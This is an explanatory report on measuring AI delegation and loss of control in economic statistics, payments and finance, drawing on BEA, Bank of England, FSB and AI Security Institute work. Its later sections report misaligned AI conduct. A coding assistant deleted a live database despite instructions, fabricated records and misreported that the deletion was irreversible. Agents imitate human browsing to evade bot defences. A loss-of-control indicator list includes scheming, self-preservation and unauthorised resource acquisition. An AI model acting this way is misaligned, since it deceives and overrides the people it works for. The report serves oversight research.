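Economists at the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates US GDP, do not treat AI as a separate type of asset. *Concepts and Challenges of Measuring Production of Artificial Intelligence* (Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak, 2025) uses simplified examples to show where AI is counted instead.

| What a company does | How the accounts record it |
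|---|---|
| Pays a software firm $100 for a customer-service program that uses AI | $100 of investment in software |
| Develops such a program itself | $50 of investment in research and $50 in software, matched by $100 of operating surplus |
| Pays $25 for three months' use of an AI code generator and sells the resulting software for $100 | $25 of purchased services, with $25 of value added at the AI supplier and $75 at the company |

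Operating surplus is roughly profit before depreciation. If a code generator helps a company finish its work with fewer programmers, the gain goes into operating surplus, where accountants can't separate it from gains due to shrewd management or high prices. They have the same trouble with software that companies develop for themselves. US investment in such software was $97.4 billion in 2024, according to FRED's *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products* (2025), but that figure doesn't show how much of it was AI.

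Spending on data centres is easier to see, and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) makes it central to explaining how the national accounts capture the AI boom. But this spending is a poor guide to AI's share of production. Axios points out that much of the equipment comes from abroad, and statisticians subtract imports when they calculate GDP. If a company spends $100 million on imported servers, investment and imports both rise by that amount, leaving GDP unchanged.

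Coyle and Poquiz report that the 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for calculating GDP, classifies AI as a distinct type of software. BEA's *Reclassifying Own-Account Data as a Capital Asset* explains that the standard also recommends that data organisations produce for their own use should count as a capital asset. Accountants would value these data at what they cost to produce, so the accounts would not show how much depends on them. If an AI system relied on a customer database to set every price in a supermarket chain, the accounts would still record the database at the cost of compiling it.

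Statisticians could also build a satellite account, a separate set of figures that gathers activity scattered across many industries. BEA already has one for tourism and another for the digital economy. No category in BEA's detailed tables consists only of AI, so to build an account for AI, the agency would have to find the relevant products, estimate how much of each was AI and trace which industries produced it.

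In *Where is AI in GDP statistics?*, Korinek and McKelvey (2026) give a preliminary estimate that the US AI sector's GDP was about $250 billion in 2025, or roughly 0.8% of the total. They estimate that it grew by about 2,600% a year after adjusting for improvements in AI quality. The adjustment greatly raises the growth rate because a model that gives far better answers at the same price adds a great deal to "real" AI output, even if no more money changes hands and nobody delegates anything new to AI.

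BEA has also looked for AI's effects indirectly. Highfill and Samuels sorted industries by the share of their firms that used AI in 2022. After 2021, productivity grew about two percentage points a year faster in the industries with the heaviest use, relative to the others and to earlier trends. When they sorted industries by AI use in 2018 instead, the estimate was less than half as large and no longer statistically significant. Industries counted as heavy users if at least about 7% of their firms used AI, so the result is weak evidence of what happens when AI does most of the work.

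### An illustrative AI share of GDP

The AI share of GDP that Kulveit and colleagues proposed has a more basic problem than missing data. Suppose a company has value added of 100, meaning its sales exceed its purchases from other firms by 100. It pays 60 in wages and keeps 40 as profit. It then replaces many of its staff with AI. Wages fall to 20, the company buys AI services for 10, and its profit rises to 70.

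The three amounts still add up to 100, but 10 of it now counts as the AI supplier's income. The company has saved 40 in wages, of which 10 goes to the supplier and 30 to its own profit. An analyst could calculate AI's share of the 100 in at least two ways:

- The AI supplier's income gives a share of at most 10%. It is a maximum because the supplier pays programmers, chip makers and electricity companies out of the 10.
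- The replaced tasks, valued at their old wages, give a share of 40%.

Competition between suppliers could cut the price of the AI services from 10 to 2. The share based on the supplier's income would fall to 2%, although the AI would be doing the same work. If the company developed the AI itself, that share would be zero. The share based on old wages would stay at 40% in both cases, but it would become harder to calculate over time. After ten years, people might no longer know what a person would charge for the work, and tasks that only AI has ever done have no old wage.

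Neither share shows who is in control. Of the 100, the remaining staff receive 20, the owners 70 and the supplier 10, which it passes on to other people and companies. The AI system receives nothing, and the accounts would look the same whether managers chose what the company made or approved whatever the AI system proposed.

A more revealing figure would be how much the company would lose if the AI stopped. The accounts don't include it, because it depends on something that hasn't happened.

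Labour's share of income is easier to track, and Coyle and Poquiz recommend watching it. In the example it falls from 60% to about 20%, which shows that production now depends much less on human work and is evidence for one step in the argument about gradual disempowerment. But labour's share also fell considerably between the 1950s and recent decades, so AI is only one possible explanation for a further fall.

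### What economists want agencies to collect

EIG published Goldschlag's list of 11 proposals in June 2026. He wants better evidence on jobs and productivity, and none is specifically about control. The table lists the five proposals that could reveal the most about control. The first two rows cover one proposal, which involves two surveys.

| Proposal | What it would show | Use for measuring delegation |
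|---|---|---|
| Ask about AI every year in the Annual Business Survey | AI use at 300,000 to 850,000 businesses | Has room for detailed questions, but results can be two years old |
| Run the extra BTOS questions more often | How businesses use AI and which tasks it takes over | The quickest place to add questions |
| Ask about AI in the monthly survey of job openings | Hires and departures that firms attribute to AI | A poor fit, since the form is short and asks for counts |
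| Ask about AI in the monthly household employment survey | How people use AI at work and at home | Could ask workers whether they can overrule it |
| Link survey answers to employment records | Hiring and departures at firms that use AI | Could show whether people who know the work have left |
| Share data between AI companies and agencies | Which businesses buy AI and how heavily they use it | Could reveal how often agents act without approval |

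Three of the others would improve the employment records by adding workers' occupations, quicker reports of new hires and more university records. The last three would identify new AI businesses, standardise the usage figures that large AI companies produce and support research with confidential data.

The linked records could be more useful for measuring revocability than Goldschlag's paper suggests. Suppose 1,000 firms say that AI now places their orders. If the records included occupations, a statistician could see how many purchasing staff those firms still employed two years later. If most of those staff had left, the firms would find it hard to return the work to people, even if their managers believed otherwise. Washington State already requires employers to report occupations, but other states would have to collect them in a compatible way.

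Coyle and Poquiz think the first step is to find out which AI services businesses buy. Surveys usually group these services with other software, so agencies know whether a firm uses AI but not how much it spends on AI or which services it buys. The Census Bureau planned a question about AI expenses for the 2025 wave of its Annual Integrated Economic Survey, but only the 2023 data were available by mid-2026, so the answers may not appear until 2027 or 2028. Data on purchases also leave out free services. In 2025, ChatGPT had some 400 million weekly users and about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service.

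Even complete data on purchases would miss changes in how businesses work. Coyle and Poquiz compare this to the arrival of steam engines. Tables of purchases would have shown factories buying more engines and selling more cotton, but seeing that production had moved from homes into factories would have required counting the factories and their workers. For AI agents, the equivalent might be counting the decisions they now make without a person's approval. Coyle and Poquiz recommend collecting more data on how people use their time at work, which could show how long they spend reviewing AI's output.

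*Counting AI*, a Brookings paper by the economists Christos Makridis and Erik Brynjolfsson, focuses on assets that companies build around AI, such as curated data, prompt libraries and systems for testing models. Accountants usually record the cost of these assets as an ordinary expense, so the assets don't appear in the capital stock. Measuring them could also help estimate revocability, because a company that has spent $50 million fitting its operations around one AI system would lose much of that investment by giving up the system.

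Makridis and Brynjolfsson also support an index of how intensively each industry and region uses generative AI. AI companies already count the tokens, or fragments of text, that their models process. For the index, the companies would convert these counts to a common unit and report totals that did not identify customers. The index could be far timelier than a survey, but an agent that reconsidered one purchase 50 times would add more to it than an agent that made ten purchases without reconsidering any. To help measure delegation, the index would have to separate text that people read from text that triggers an action.

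### Three questions an agency could ask

The Census Bureau could add questions like these to the BTOS and later to the Annual Business Survey:

1. In the last two weeks, did AI do any of the following for this business without an employee approving it first? (Order or pay for goods or services; set prices; accept or reject customers, job applicants or claims; change software or equipment settings; none of these; don't know.)
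2. In the last 12 months, did this business test whether employees would notice a wrong decision by AI? (Yes, and they noticed most; yes, and they missed most; no; don't know.)
3. When did employees last do this work for a full day without AI? (In the last month; in the last year; longer ago; never; don't know.)

The questions are about events because a business can easily misjudge its own control, as the ICO found with recruitment tools. Businesses whose AI did none of the listed things would skip the last two questions. The table shows how the grocer might answer at each stage if she tested her staff while they could still judge the orders.

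| Question | AI forecasts sales | Agent orders within limits | She can no longer judge the orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the business use AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Did AI act without approval? | None of these | Ordered and paid | Ordered and paid |
| Would employees notice a wrong decision? | Skipped | Yes, most | No test |
| When did they last work without AI? | Skipped | In the last month | Longer ago |

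The answers at the last stage would justify a closer look, but they wouldn't prove that she had lost control. A careful business might never have run a test, and one that worked without AI during a power cut might have managed very badly. Researchers could visit a few hundred of the businesses that replied, run planted-error tests and see how well the answers predicted the results.

If 500 of 25,000 responding businesses (2%) said that AI had placed orders without approval, the 95% confidence interval would be about 1.8% to 2.2%, assuming a simple random sample. The low response rate is a bigger worry than sampling error, because managers who have lost track of what their AI does may also be less likely to answer surveys.

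### Cost, confidentiality and legislation

Three extra questions would not take respondents long. If all three took a minute, 25,000 businesses would together spend about 400 hours on them in each round. But businesses won't complete a form that is too long, so the new questions might displace others. The Census Bureau also interviews people who would fill in the form to check that they understand new questions, and it rewrites or drops any questions they can't answer.

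A satellite account would cost much more. Highfill and colleagues say that BEA would need dedicated staff, that it often has to buy private data, and that a new account can take years to develop. The money usually comes from Congress or other government agencies. Neither Goldschlag nor Brookings gives a total cost for what they propose.

Current political proposals would mostly produce figures about jobs. Goldschlag describes two bills, Senator Jim Banks's AI Workforce PREPARE Act and a draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Both would centralize AI measurement in an AI Workforce Research Hub, which the Trump administration also plans to set up. According to Brookings, the hub would study adoption, displacement and wages. In March 2026, senators from both parties asked the agencies to count the hires, job postings and layoffs directly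 related to businesses' use of AI. The hub could also ask about delegation if that were added to its topics.

Confidentiality limits how much detail the agencies can publish. The Census Bureau withholds figures that might reveal an individual business's answers, and about 28% of the state-level BTOS figures on AI use from 2023 to 2025 are missing for this reason. If 250 businesses in a small state replied and 2% let AI place orders, the figure would be based on five businesses, and the bureau might have to withhold it.

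Title 13, the law that protects these answers, also restricts the bureau to using them for statistics. If a bank reported that its AI approved loans without review and that its staff had missed most of the planted mistakes, the bureau could count the bank in a national total but could not identify it to the bank's supervisor.

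## What can safety institutes and financial supervisors see?

A financial supervisor can ask a bank the Census Bureau's questions directly and act on the answers. But it sees little of the agents that the bank's customers use, or of companies it doesn't regulate. Safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced AI systems, mostly study what a model can do, which doesn't show what people later allow it to do. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried to fill part of this gap by counting the tools that developers publish for agents.

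### How agents get their tools

Since November 2024, many developers have connected agents to their tools with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the UK AI Security Institute's *How are AI Agents used?* compares to a universal plug. A developer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers one or more tools to any compatible agent. It works roughly like this:

1. The agent's software asks the server which tools it offers.
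2. The server returns a list that describes each tool and the details it needs. A payment tool might need an amount and a recipient.
3. The agent chooses a tool and fills in the details.
4. The server carries out the action and returns the result.

Developers publish many of these servers on GitHub, where anyone can count them. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, searched GitHub for projects that mention "mcp server" and have at least one star, which is a user's bookmark. He added servers from Smithery, a public registry, for a total of 73,338 candidates. After he removed duplicates, projects without stars and pages that only described servers, 19,388 servers remained, with 177,436 tools between them.

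Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools into three kinds. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it and action tools change something. Stein also used the model to label each tool by the kind of work it supports, whether its server can handle payments, and whether the server gives access to an open environment, such as the web, or a restricted one, such as a single company's service. To check the labels, Stein had people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning classify samples of 100 tools or servers.

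| What Claude judged | Agreement with people | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Perception, reasoning or action | 81% | 0.7 |
| Kind of work | 78% | 0.32 |
| Payment powers | 83% | 0.42 |
| Open or restricted environment | 72% | 0.3 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how much more people agreed than they would by chance, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Correcting for chance matters here because about four fifths of the servers give access only to a restricted environment. Two people who labelled servers at random in those proportions would agree 68% of the time, so 72% agreement is weak evidence that a label is right. The labels for action tools are much more reliable.

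### The shift towards action tools

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%. The institute's blog post gives the overall starting share as 24%, with the same final share of 65%.

Claude's classification errors are unlikely to have created this trend if their rate stayed constant. If Claude had missed 10% of action tools and wrongly counted 10% of other tools as action tools, the true share would have risen from about 21% to 69%, which is steeper than the reported rise.

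The growth came mainly from general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a web browser or a whole computer. General-purpose tools of all kinds grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and 94% of those downloads were for tools that can act. Stein infers that agents may be taking their most consequential actions in the least controlled environments. A company can foresee what an agent might do with a tool for sending invoices, but an agent with a browser can do nearly anything on the web that its user could.

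The choice of unit matters here, as it does for payments. Action tools make up only 36% of published tools, but people download the popular ones very often. Servers from registered companies account for 45 million of the 78 million downloads in the study but offer just 5% of the tools.

Software development and other IT work accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. To estimate the stakes of each kind of work, Stein used a US survey in which workers rated how far their decisions affect other people and their employer's money or reputation. Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations. Finance is the main exception, with more action tools in high-stakes occupations than expected from the overall pattern. But a tool for a high-stakes job may do only a low-stakes part of it. The medical tools Stein found, for example, could process images but not authorise prescriptions.

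### Payment tools and AI authorship

The number of servers with payment tools rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Stein had Claude place each server on a scale:

| Level | What the server can do |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing to do with payments |
| 1 | Show invoices or past payments |
| 2 | Create a payment request or link |
| 3 | Pay through another company, such as PayPal |
| 4 | Pay directly, for example on a blockchain |

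The paper describes the 1,578 as servers that can execute payments, but its chart caption refers to servers with "any tools for payments", which could include servers that only show invoices. An indicator of delegation should leave out the first three levels and report the last two separately, because payments on a blockchain are harder to stop or reverse.

Payment servers became about 34 times as numerous, but the number of tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold over roughly the same period, from around 4,900 to 177,000, so payments don't seem to have become a larger share of the total. A large number of servers also doesn't mean that much money is moving. Payments from agents' own wallets probably total only tens of millions of dollars.

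AI systems increasingly help write these tools. The share of new servers with signs of AI help rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. Stein counted a server if its project showed at least one of four signs in its first month: a label naming an AI co-author, a settings file for an AI coding tool, a contribution from an AI tool's account, or a mention of such a tool in the project's records.

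Part of the increase must come from better labelling. Claude Code, which normally signs its work, came out in February 2025, a month after the series begins. Before then, AI help was less likely to leave a trace. Claude accounts for 69% of the servers with signs of AI help. Stein's method still misses a lot of AI help. In a check of 197 projects, a commercial detector classified the descriptions of 85 as AI-written, and Stein's method had flagged only 24 of those projects. It had also flagged 31 projects that the detector did not. The two methods detect different things, since a person may use AI to write the description but not the code, or the reverse.

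A tool can also have a settings file or a co-author label even if a person planned all of it. The 62% therefore measures adoption of AI by people who build tools. Stein is more concerned that agents could start writing their own tools as they need them. Those tools would never appear on GitHub, so counting public ones would stop being useful.

### What a count of tools leaves out

Stein could match only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers to download records, and those records count installations rather than use. A company that starts a fresh virtual machine for every test might install the same server a thousand times and never use it. Another might install it once and use it all year, or connect to a copy running on somebody else's computer, which requires no download. Stein thinks the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

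The study also treats each installation as one use of every tool on the server. Suppose a server offers 15 tools that click, type or upload and five that only read pages. Even if its users only read pages, each installation adds 15 uses of action tools and five uses of perception tools to the totals. Large bundles of action tools could therefore raise the reported share of action tools without agents acting more often.

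This method misses private tools. A bank that lets an agent approve refunds would probably write the connection itself and keep it on its own network. The method also can't show what agents do with general-purpose tools. If an agent buys groceries by clicking through a supermarket's website, the study records a browser tool, not a payment tool. Stein suggests also tracking published "skills", which are written instructions for using tools to do a particular job, such as filing a tax return.

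The method's main advantage is speed. An unofficial server for Google Calendar appeared in December 2024, four months before Anthropic added its own connection and eight months before OpenAI did. One example chosen afterwards doesn't establish how often public tools appear before wider use, but it is a reason to monitor them. The table summarises Stein's comparison of the method with three others.

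| Method | How early it picks up a new use | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting public tools | Early | Private tools, and who uses the public ones |
| Collecting news, job adverts and company web pages | Early | Whatever companies don't announce |
| Interviewing or surveying regulated companies | Months or a year later | Companies and customers outside the survey |
| Reviewing usage data from AI companies | Once people start using it | Uses that the AI company doesn't monitor |

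Stein recommends counting tools first, to find out where to look, and then using surveys and usage data to study those areas closely.

### Four measures for agents in finance

The Bank of England worked with the institute on the study, and payments were its test case. As a next step for finance, Stein proposes a framework that could track four things about what agents do, rather than which tools exist.

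The first is the share of all transactions that agents carry out. This share could be tiny by value but large by count, as with the grocer's orders, so a supervisor would want both figures.

The second is how concentrated those actions are in particular markets or at particular times. Agents might make 2% of a day's trades but 40% of the trades in one small company's shares during the last ten minutes, which a market-wide average would not show.

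The third is correlation, or how far agents act alike. Suppose 1,000 agents trade for different investors, and each agent's net buying or selling in an hour has a standard deviation of £1 million. The standard deviation of their combined order is:

£1 million × √(N + N × (N − 1) × ρ)

Here N is the number of agents and ρ is the average correlation between any two of them. If the agents act independently, ρ is zero and the result is about £32 million, because most of their orders cancel out. If ρ is 0.1, it is about £318 million. If they all do the same thing, it is £1 billion. Their share of trading could be identical in all three cases, so a supervisor who measured only the share would miss a tenfold increase in the pressure they could put on prices. A shared underlying model is one obvious source of correlation.

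The fourth is early signs of stress that agents have caused, such as failed payments or sudden withdrawals. Stein mentions possible "agent bank runs", in which many savers' agents withdraw money at once. An analyst could check whether agents were responsible by comparing accounts that agents manage with similar accounts that people manage. If 3% of the money left the agent-managed accounts in ten minutes and 0.1% left the others, agents would be a likely cause. If both groups lost 3%, bad news about the bank would be a better explanation.

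None of the four measures shows who is in control. Savers might have told their agents to move money as soon as a better rate appeared. The agents would then be doing what the savers wanted, even though no saver intended the combined result. A useful fifth measure would be how long a bank would take to pause payments by agents and what its customers would lose while it did so. Stein also sets no level at which any of these figures should cause alarm.

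### What the Bank of England has found so far

Nobody yet publishes these figures for the UK. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which looks for threats to the financial system as a whole, has relied on other evidence. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little sign that financial firms were using advanced AI for core decisions, such as those on lending, insurance or trading. Firms thought the gains did not justify the risk because such systems were hard to predict and interpret. The committee expected the risk to grow, potentially fast, and asked the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates firms' conduct, to study AI agents in payments and financial markets.

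CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reports that 52% of finance firms in a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance were already using agentic AI. This finding and the FPC's could both be right, because the survey figure describes adoption, while the FPC was asking about delegation of important decisions. A firm can use an agent to summarise research, for example, without letting it buy anything.

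Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised the Bank of England for taking a "wait and see" approach. Sarah Breeden, the deputy governor for financial stability, rejects this description. Her *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026) lists the Bank's sources of evidence, which include a survey every two years, meetings with firms, intelligence from market participants and a consortium of outside experts. The Bank also works with the AI Security Institute on the risks from AI agents.

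The survey comes closest to measuring delegation. In the 2024 edition, firms reported that 55% of their uses of AI involved some automated decision-making and only 2% were fully autonomous. But like the government registers of AI tools, the survey counted uses rather than decisions, so the 2% could account for most of the decisions. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) presents a fourth survey, which allows comparisons over time where the questions haven't changed.

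A survey of regulated firms can also miss AI systems that the firms' customers use, and this gap matters more for agents than for older software. If a customer's agent pays from her bank account, the bank may see an ordinary payment from her. The bank could truthfully report that none of its own AI systems makes payments, even if agents made a tenth of the payments it handled.

Breeden went further in *Agents of change* (June 2026), arguing that supervisors need to know whether the financial system can "observe and contain" the behaviour of AI models, as well as whether firms use them well. She considers it unrealistic to expect a person to approve everything an agent does. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of an agent's design lead to herding, where agents all buy or sell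 together. Simulations can't show how much herding happens in real markets, but supervisors could use them to decide which kinds of agent to watch.

Breeden also raised the idea of a kill switch that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. By the end of September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*). To stop only the agents, an exchange would have to know which orders came from them. Otherwise it would have to stop everyone from trading, including people trying to correct the agents' mistakes.

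Meanwhile, cyberattacks had become the FPC's most pressing AI concern. The Bank of England's *Financial Policy Committee Record* (2026) from July focuses on models that can find and exploit software weaknesses faster than firms can repair them, and it calls system-wide monitoring increasingly important. The committee returned to agents in November, when it examined how markets could be affected if many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Stein's third measure would track this danger.

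### The Financial Stability Board

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Bailey chairs, coordinates financial authorities across the G20 countries. Its October 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, found that most FSB members were at an early stage of monitoring AI. They defined AI differently, which made their figures hard to compare, and they struggled to judge how critical a particular AI service was to a firm.

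The report suggests indicators of how much financial firms depend on outside AI suppliers, including how easily a firm could replace one. This is similar to revocability, but it concerns losing control to a supplier rather than to AI systems. A bank that could switch from one company's model to another's within a day would depend less on its supplier, yet it might be just as unable to work without AI.

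In June 2026 the FSB opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI. CNA reports that the FSB called for tighter safeguards on AI agents, which it considers a distinct challenge to human oversight. Sound practices are guidance for firms on supervising their own agents. They would produce statistics only if supervisors also asked firms to count the same things in the same way.

### Why payments are a good place to look

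Much of what an AI agent does leaves no record outside the company that runs it, but its payments have to pass through someone else's system. Denton argues in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* that this could make payments useful for monitoring and restraining agents. Denton works in the Bank of England's payments division but wrote in a personal capacity.

Payments come with amounts, so an analyst can add them up. A fairly small number of banks, card networks and payment companies handle most of them. These companies already have to identify their customers, look for money laundering and block payments to people under sanctions. They could use some of the same systems to flag an AI agent that suddenly started buying large amounts of computing power. They can also refuse a payment. A government could later relax any limits that proved unnecessary.

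Denton suggests that regulators could cap how much an agent may spend, restrict what it may buy, or require people to register wallets that agents control. Registration would help measurement most, because it would give analysts a list of accounts to add up.

Payment records still need to include more information than they do now. Denton describes a *Washington Post* journalist whose OpenAI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him first. His bank's record would probably have looked as if he had bought the groceries himself. An analyst would want to know that he hadn't approved the purchase, and only the agent's own records would show that.

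AI agents could use cryptocurrency to avoid banks, though Denton points out that they would still need to exchange it for ordinary money to buy most things. That exchange would leave a record of how much an agent moved in or out of cryptocurrency, but not of what it bought in between. Denton's claim that AI systems can't act at a meaningful scale without access to finance is too strong, because a break-in like the one at Hugging Face doesn't require any payment that a bank could block.

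### Agent identifiers and activity logs

An identifier would let other people's systems recognise an agent. In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues propose giving each running copy of an AI system an identifier that links to information about it, such as who is responsible for it. For the grocer's agent, a scheme might work like this:

1. The company that supplies the agent registers it with an issuer. The entry names her business as the principal and records the £2,000 weekly limit.
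2. The agent signs each order with a secret key.
3. The wholesaler's software checks the signature and the limit.
4. The bank marks the payment as one that an agent made.
5. The grocer's software, the wholesaler and the bank each keep a log of what happened.

The marked payments would provide the numerator for Stein's first measure. Card networks could start sooner than most, because they already issue substitute card numbers to agents. If the identifier also recorded which model the agent ran on, a supervisor could check whether agents running the same model tended to buy and sell together.

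Logs would also show what happened before and after each payment. To help distinguish delegation from control, they should record whether a person approved the action, how long that person took, whether they changed it, who last altered the agent's limits, and whether anyone reversed the result. An analyst could then calculate how much money agents had spent without approval, but would still need to plant errors to test whether the people approving payments catch them.

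Agents outside the scheme would distort the figures:

measured agent share = true agent share × fraction of agent transactions with an identifier

If agents make 10% of payments and 30% of those carry an identifier, the measured share is 3%. If 90% later carry one, the measured share triples to 9%, even though agents make no more payments than before. Supervisors would therefore have to estimate what fraction of agent payments carry no identifier, perhaps by randomly sampling unmarked payments and asking customers how they made them.

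Sampling works when people just haven't registered their agents, but it would fail if an agent or a criminal wanted to hide. Anyone can give an agent an ordinary card number and let it type the number into a website as a person would. Banks could look for payments made at inhuman speeds or hours, but an agent could time its payments to look human. Refusing unregistered agents would encourage honest users to register but give everyone else a stronger reason to pass as human. Identifiers are therefore better suited to measuring how much people openly delegate to agents than to finding a system that is covertly acquiring resources.

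### What developers and other authorities disclose

Some agents already make themselves hard to recognise by imitating human browsing to get past websites' defences against bots. Leon Staufer and colleagues report this in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which draws on public information and correspondence with developers to document 30 widely used or prominent agents.

The index also shows how little outsiders can learn from what developers publish. For 25 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no results from the developer's own safety tests, and for 23, no information about third-party testing. Developers disclosed more about what their agents could do. A supervisor can use the index to check, for example, whether an agent asks for approval by default, but not how many people have turned that setting off, because only the developer has the usage data.

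Two other public bodies could ask for such data. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published the categories that Stein adapted to sort tools by what they do. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers, and in early 2026 it asked for evidence on agent security and began work on agent standards. That work may make identifiers more compatible, but it mainly concerns how agents could fail or be attacked, which researchers can study in a laboratory without knowing how many agents are in use.

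The EU's AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers under the AI Act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must notify the Commission about them, assess the risks and report serious incidents, and the Commission can demand further information. Incident reports help find failures, though they come late, as the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. They can't measure a gradual increase in the tasks successfully delegated to agents. If agents made half of Europe's payments and nothing went wrong, developers would have no incidents to report. Neither body appears to publish a regular count of what agents do, though the Commission could ask developers for one.

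### The cost to privacy

A full log of an agent's actions could reveal more about its user than her bank statement does. It might show that she asked about a cancer drug, compared three divorce lawyers and gave money to a political party. If her agent used the same identifier everywhere, companies could combine their records to follow her from one website to another. A central database of such logs would also attract thieves.

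Supervisors need much less than this for most of Stein's measures:

| Measure | Data the supervisor needs | Does it need customers' names? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of transactions | Totals from each bank, by count and value | No |
| Concentration | The same totals for each market and hour | No |
| Correlation | Net orders each minute, grouped by the model behind the agent | No |
| Signs of stress | Failed payments and withdrawals, for agents and for people | No |
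| Investigation of one incident | The full chain of requests and approvals | Often |

Banks could calculate the totals themselves and withhold any figure based on only a few customers, as the Census Bureau does. They could keep the detailed logs for a limited time and release them only for a specific investigation. An agent could also use a different identifier with each shop, and only the issuer could link those identifiers to the agent's principal. The issuer would then hold the most sensitive records, so people would have to trust it, or the records would have to be split between several organisations.

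The power to stop agents' payments could itself be abused. Denton's options include setting up powers in advance to deny agents service in high-risk situations. If most people came to rely on agents to pay their rent and buy their food, whoever held those powers could cut off a political opponent by suspending her agent. A government could limit this risk by requiring a court to approve any order against a named person and by ensuring that the person could still pay without an agent.

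## Could the indicators give warning in time?

A regulator with the power to stop AI agents' payments would need to know when to use it. No single figure is enough. Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, and agents make a tiny fraction of the world's payments, but neither figure shows who is in control. A warning would probably have to combine several indicators. Warnings would have to be right often enough for people to act on them, and come early enough for action to help.

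### Existing dashboards and warning levels

The website *Tracking AI Influence* is meant to collect metrics of AI's influence on economic, cultural and social systems, along with news about gradual disempowerment. It focuses on AI's place in society rather than how models behave in tests, so money and computing power would fall within its scope. Such a dashboard lets readers follow several trends at once, but they must judge which combination would be alarming.

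The proposed AI Power Disparity Index would measure power among the people and organisations that shape AI, starting with four groups: academia, civil society, the technology sector and governments. For each pair, it would record what resources one group can use to influence the other, how it uses them, which of the other's actions it can affect, how much more or less likely it makes those actions, and what each side gives up as a result. For example, a technology company might use money and computing power, provided through research grants, to influence what a university's researchers study.

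The index would track the resources that people and organisations hold, but it has no category for an AI system with its own money. It would be most useful for detecting a small group using AI to take power from everyone else. The index is still a design and has no data yet. Under the proposal, panels of experts would choose the measures through repeated surveys and interviews.

In a report for the Institute for Security and Technology, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate events such as missile launches. They use "indicator" to mean a type of behaviour to watch for, and "indication" to mean documented evidence of it. They list seven indicators:

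- scheming, or covertly pursuing other goals while appearing to obey
- manipulating people, especially vulnerable ones
- deception
- self-preservation, such as resisting shutdown
- acquiring resources without authorisation
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that works in training but is wrong elsewhere
- gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

The report then defines six levels of risk, which the table summarises.

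| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that find the same behaviour |
| 3, high | Several incidents with a consistent pattern, or two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
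| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms compromised, corrective measures failing and harm at scale |

Only one of the seven indicators concerns resources. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest detecting it through unusual network connections, requests for permissions or attempts to extract data. These signs would reveal attempts to gain resources, but not how much AI systems already hold. They would also miss anything people had delegated willingly, so the level could stay at 0 even if AI systems ran every bank's lending.

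The levels are also hard to apply. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion could not be undone. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see signs of three indicators in the incident, namely deception, self-preservation and scheming. As an isolated incident that people quickly contained, it belongs at level 2. But it also involved concealment and harm, which appear under level 4 along with the three indicators, and the definition is unclear about whether one of these conditions is enough. Two analysts who agree on every fact could therefore rate the incident two levels apart. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and they warn that by level 4 the systems involved may already be in wide use.

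### Why adding up shares misleads

The simplest way to combine several shares is to average them, but an average can hide one very high share. Suppose AI controls 30% of the electricity grid, 30% of lending and 30% of hiring in one country, while in another it controls 90% of the grid but no lending or hiring. The average is 30% in both, although a failure in the second country could cut off most people's power. An index could use the highest share instead, but the more shares it covers, the more likely it is that one will be high by chance or because of an error.

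A share also doesn't show how many systems hold it. If AI controls 20% of a country's lending, twenty independent models might control 1% each, or one model might control all 20%. Banks could replace one of the twenty without much disruption, but replacing the single model would disrupt a fifth of all lending. The twenty models' mistakes would also partly cancel out.

Competition authorities have the same problem with companies, and they measure concentration by squaring each company's market share and adding the results. Here, each of the twenty models has 1/20 of the AI-controlled lending, so the sum is 20 × (1/20)², or 0.05. When a single model has all of it, the sum is 1. Dividing 1 by the sum gives the effective number of models, which is 20 in the first case and 1 in the second.

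Twenty models are only as good as twenty if they make their decisions independently. For models of equal size, a rough correction is:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

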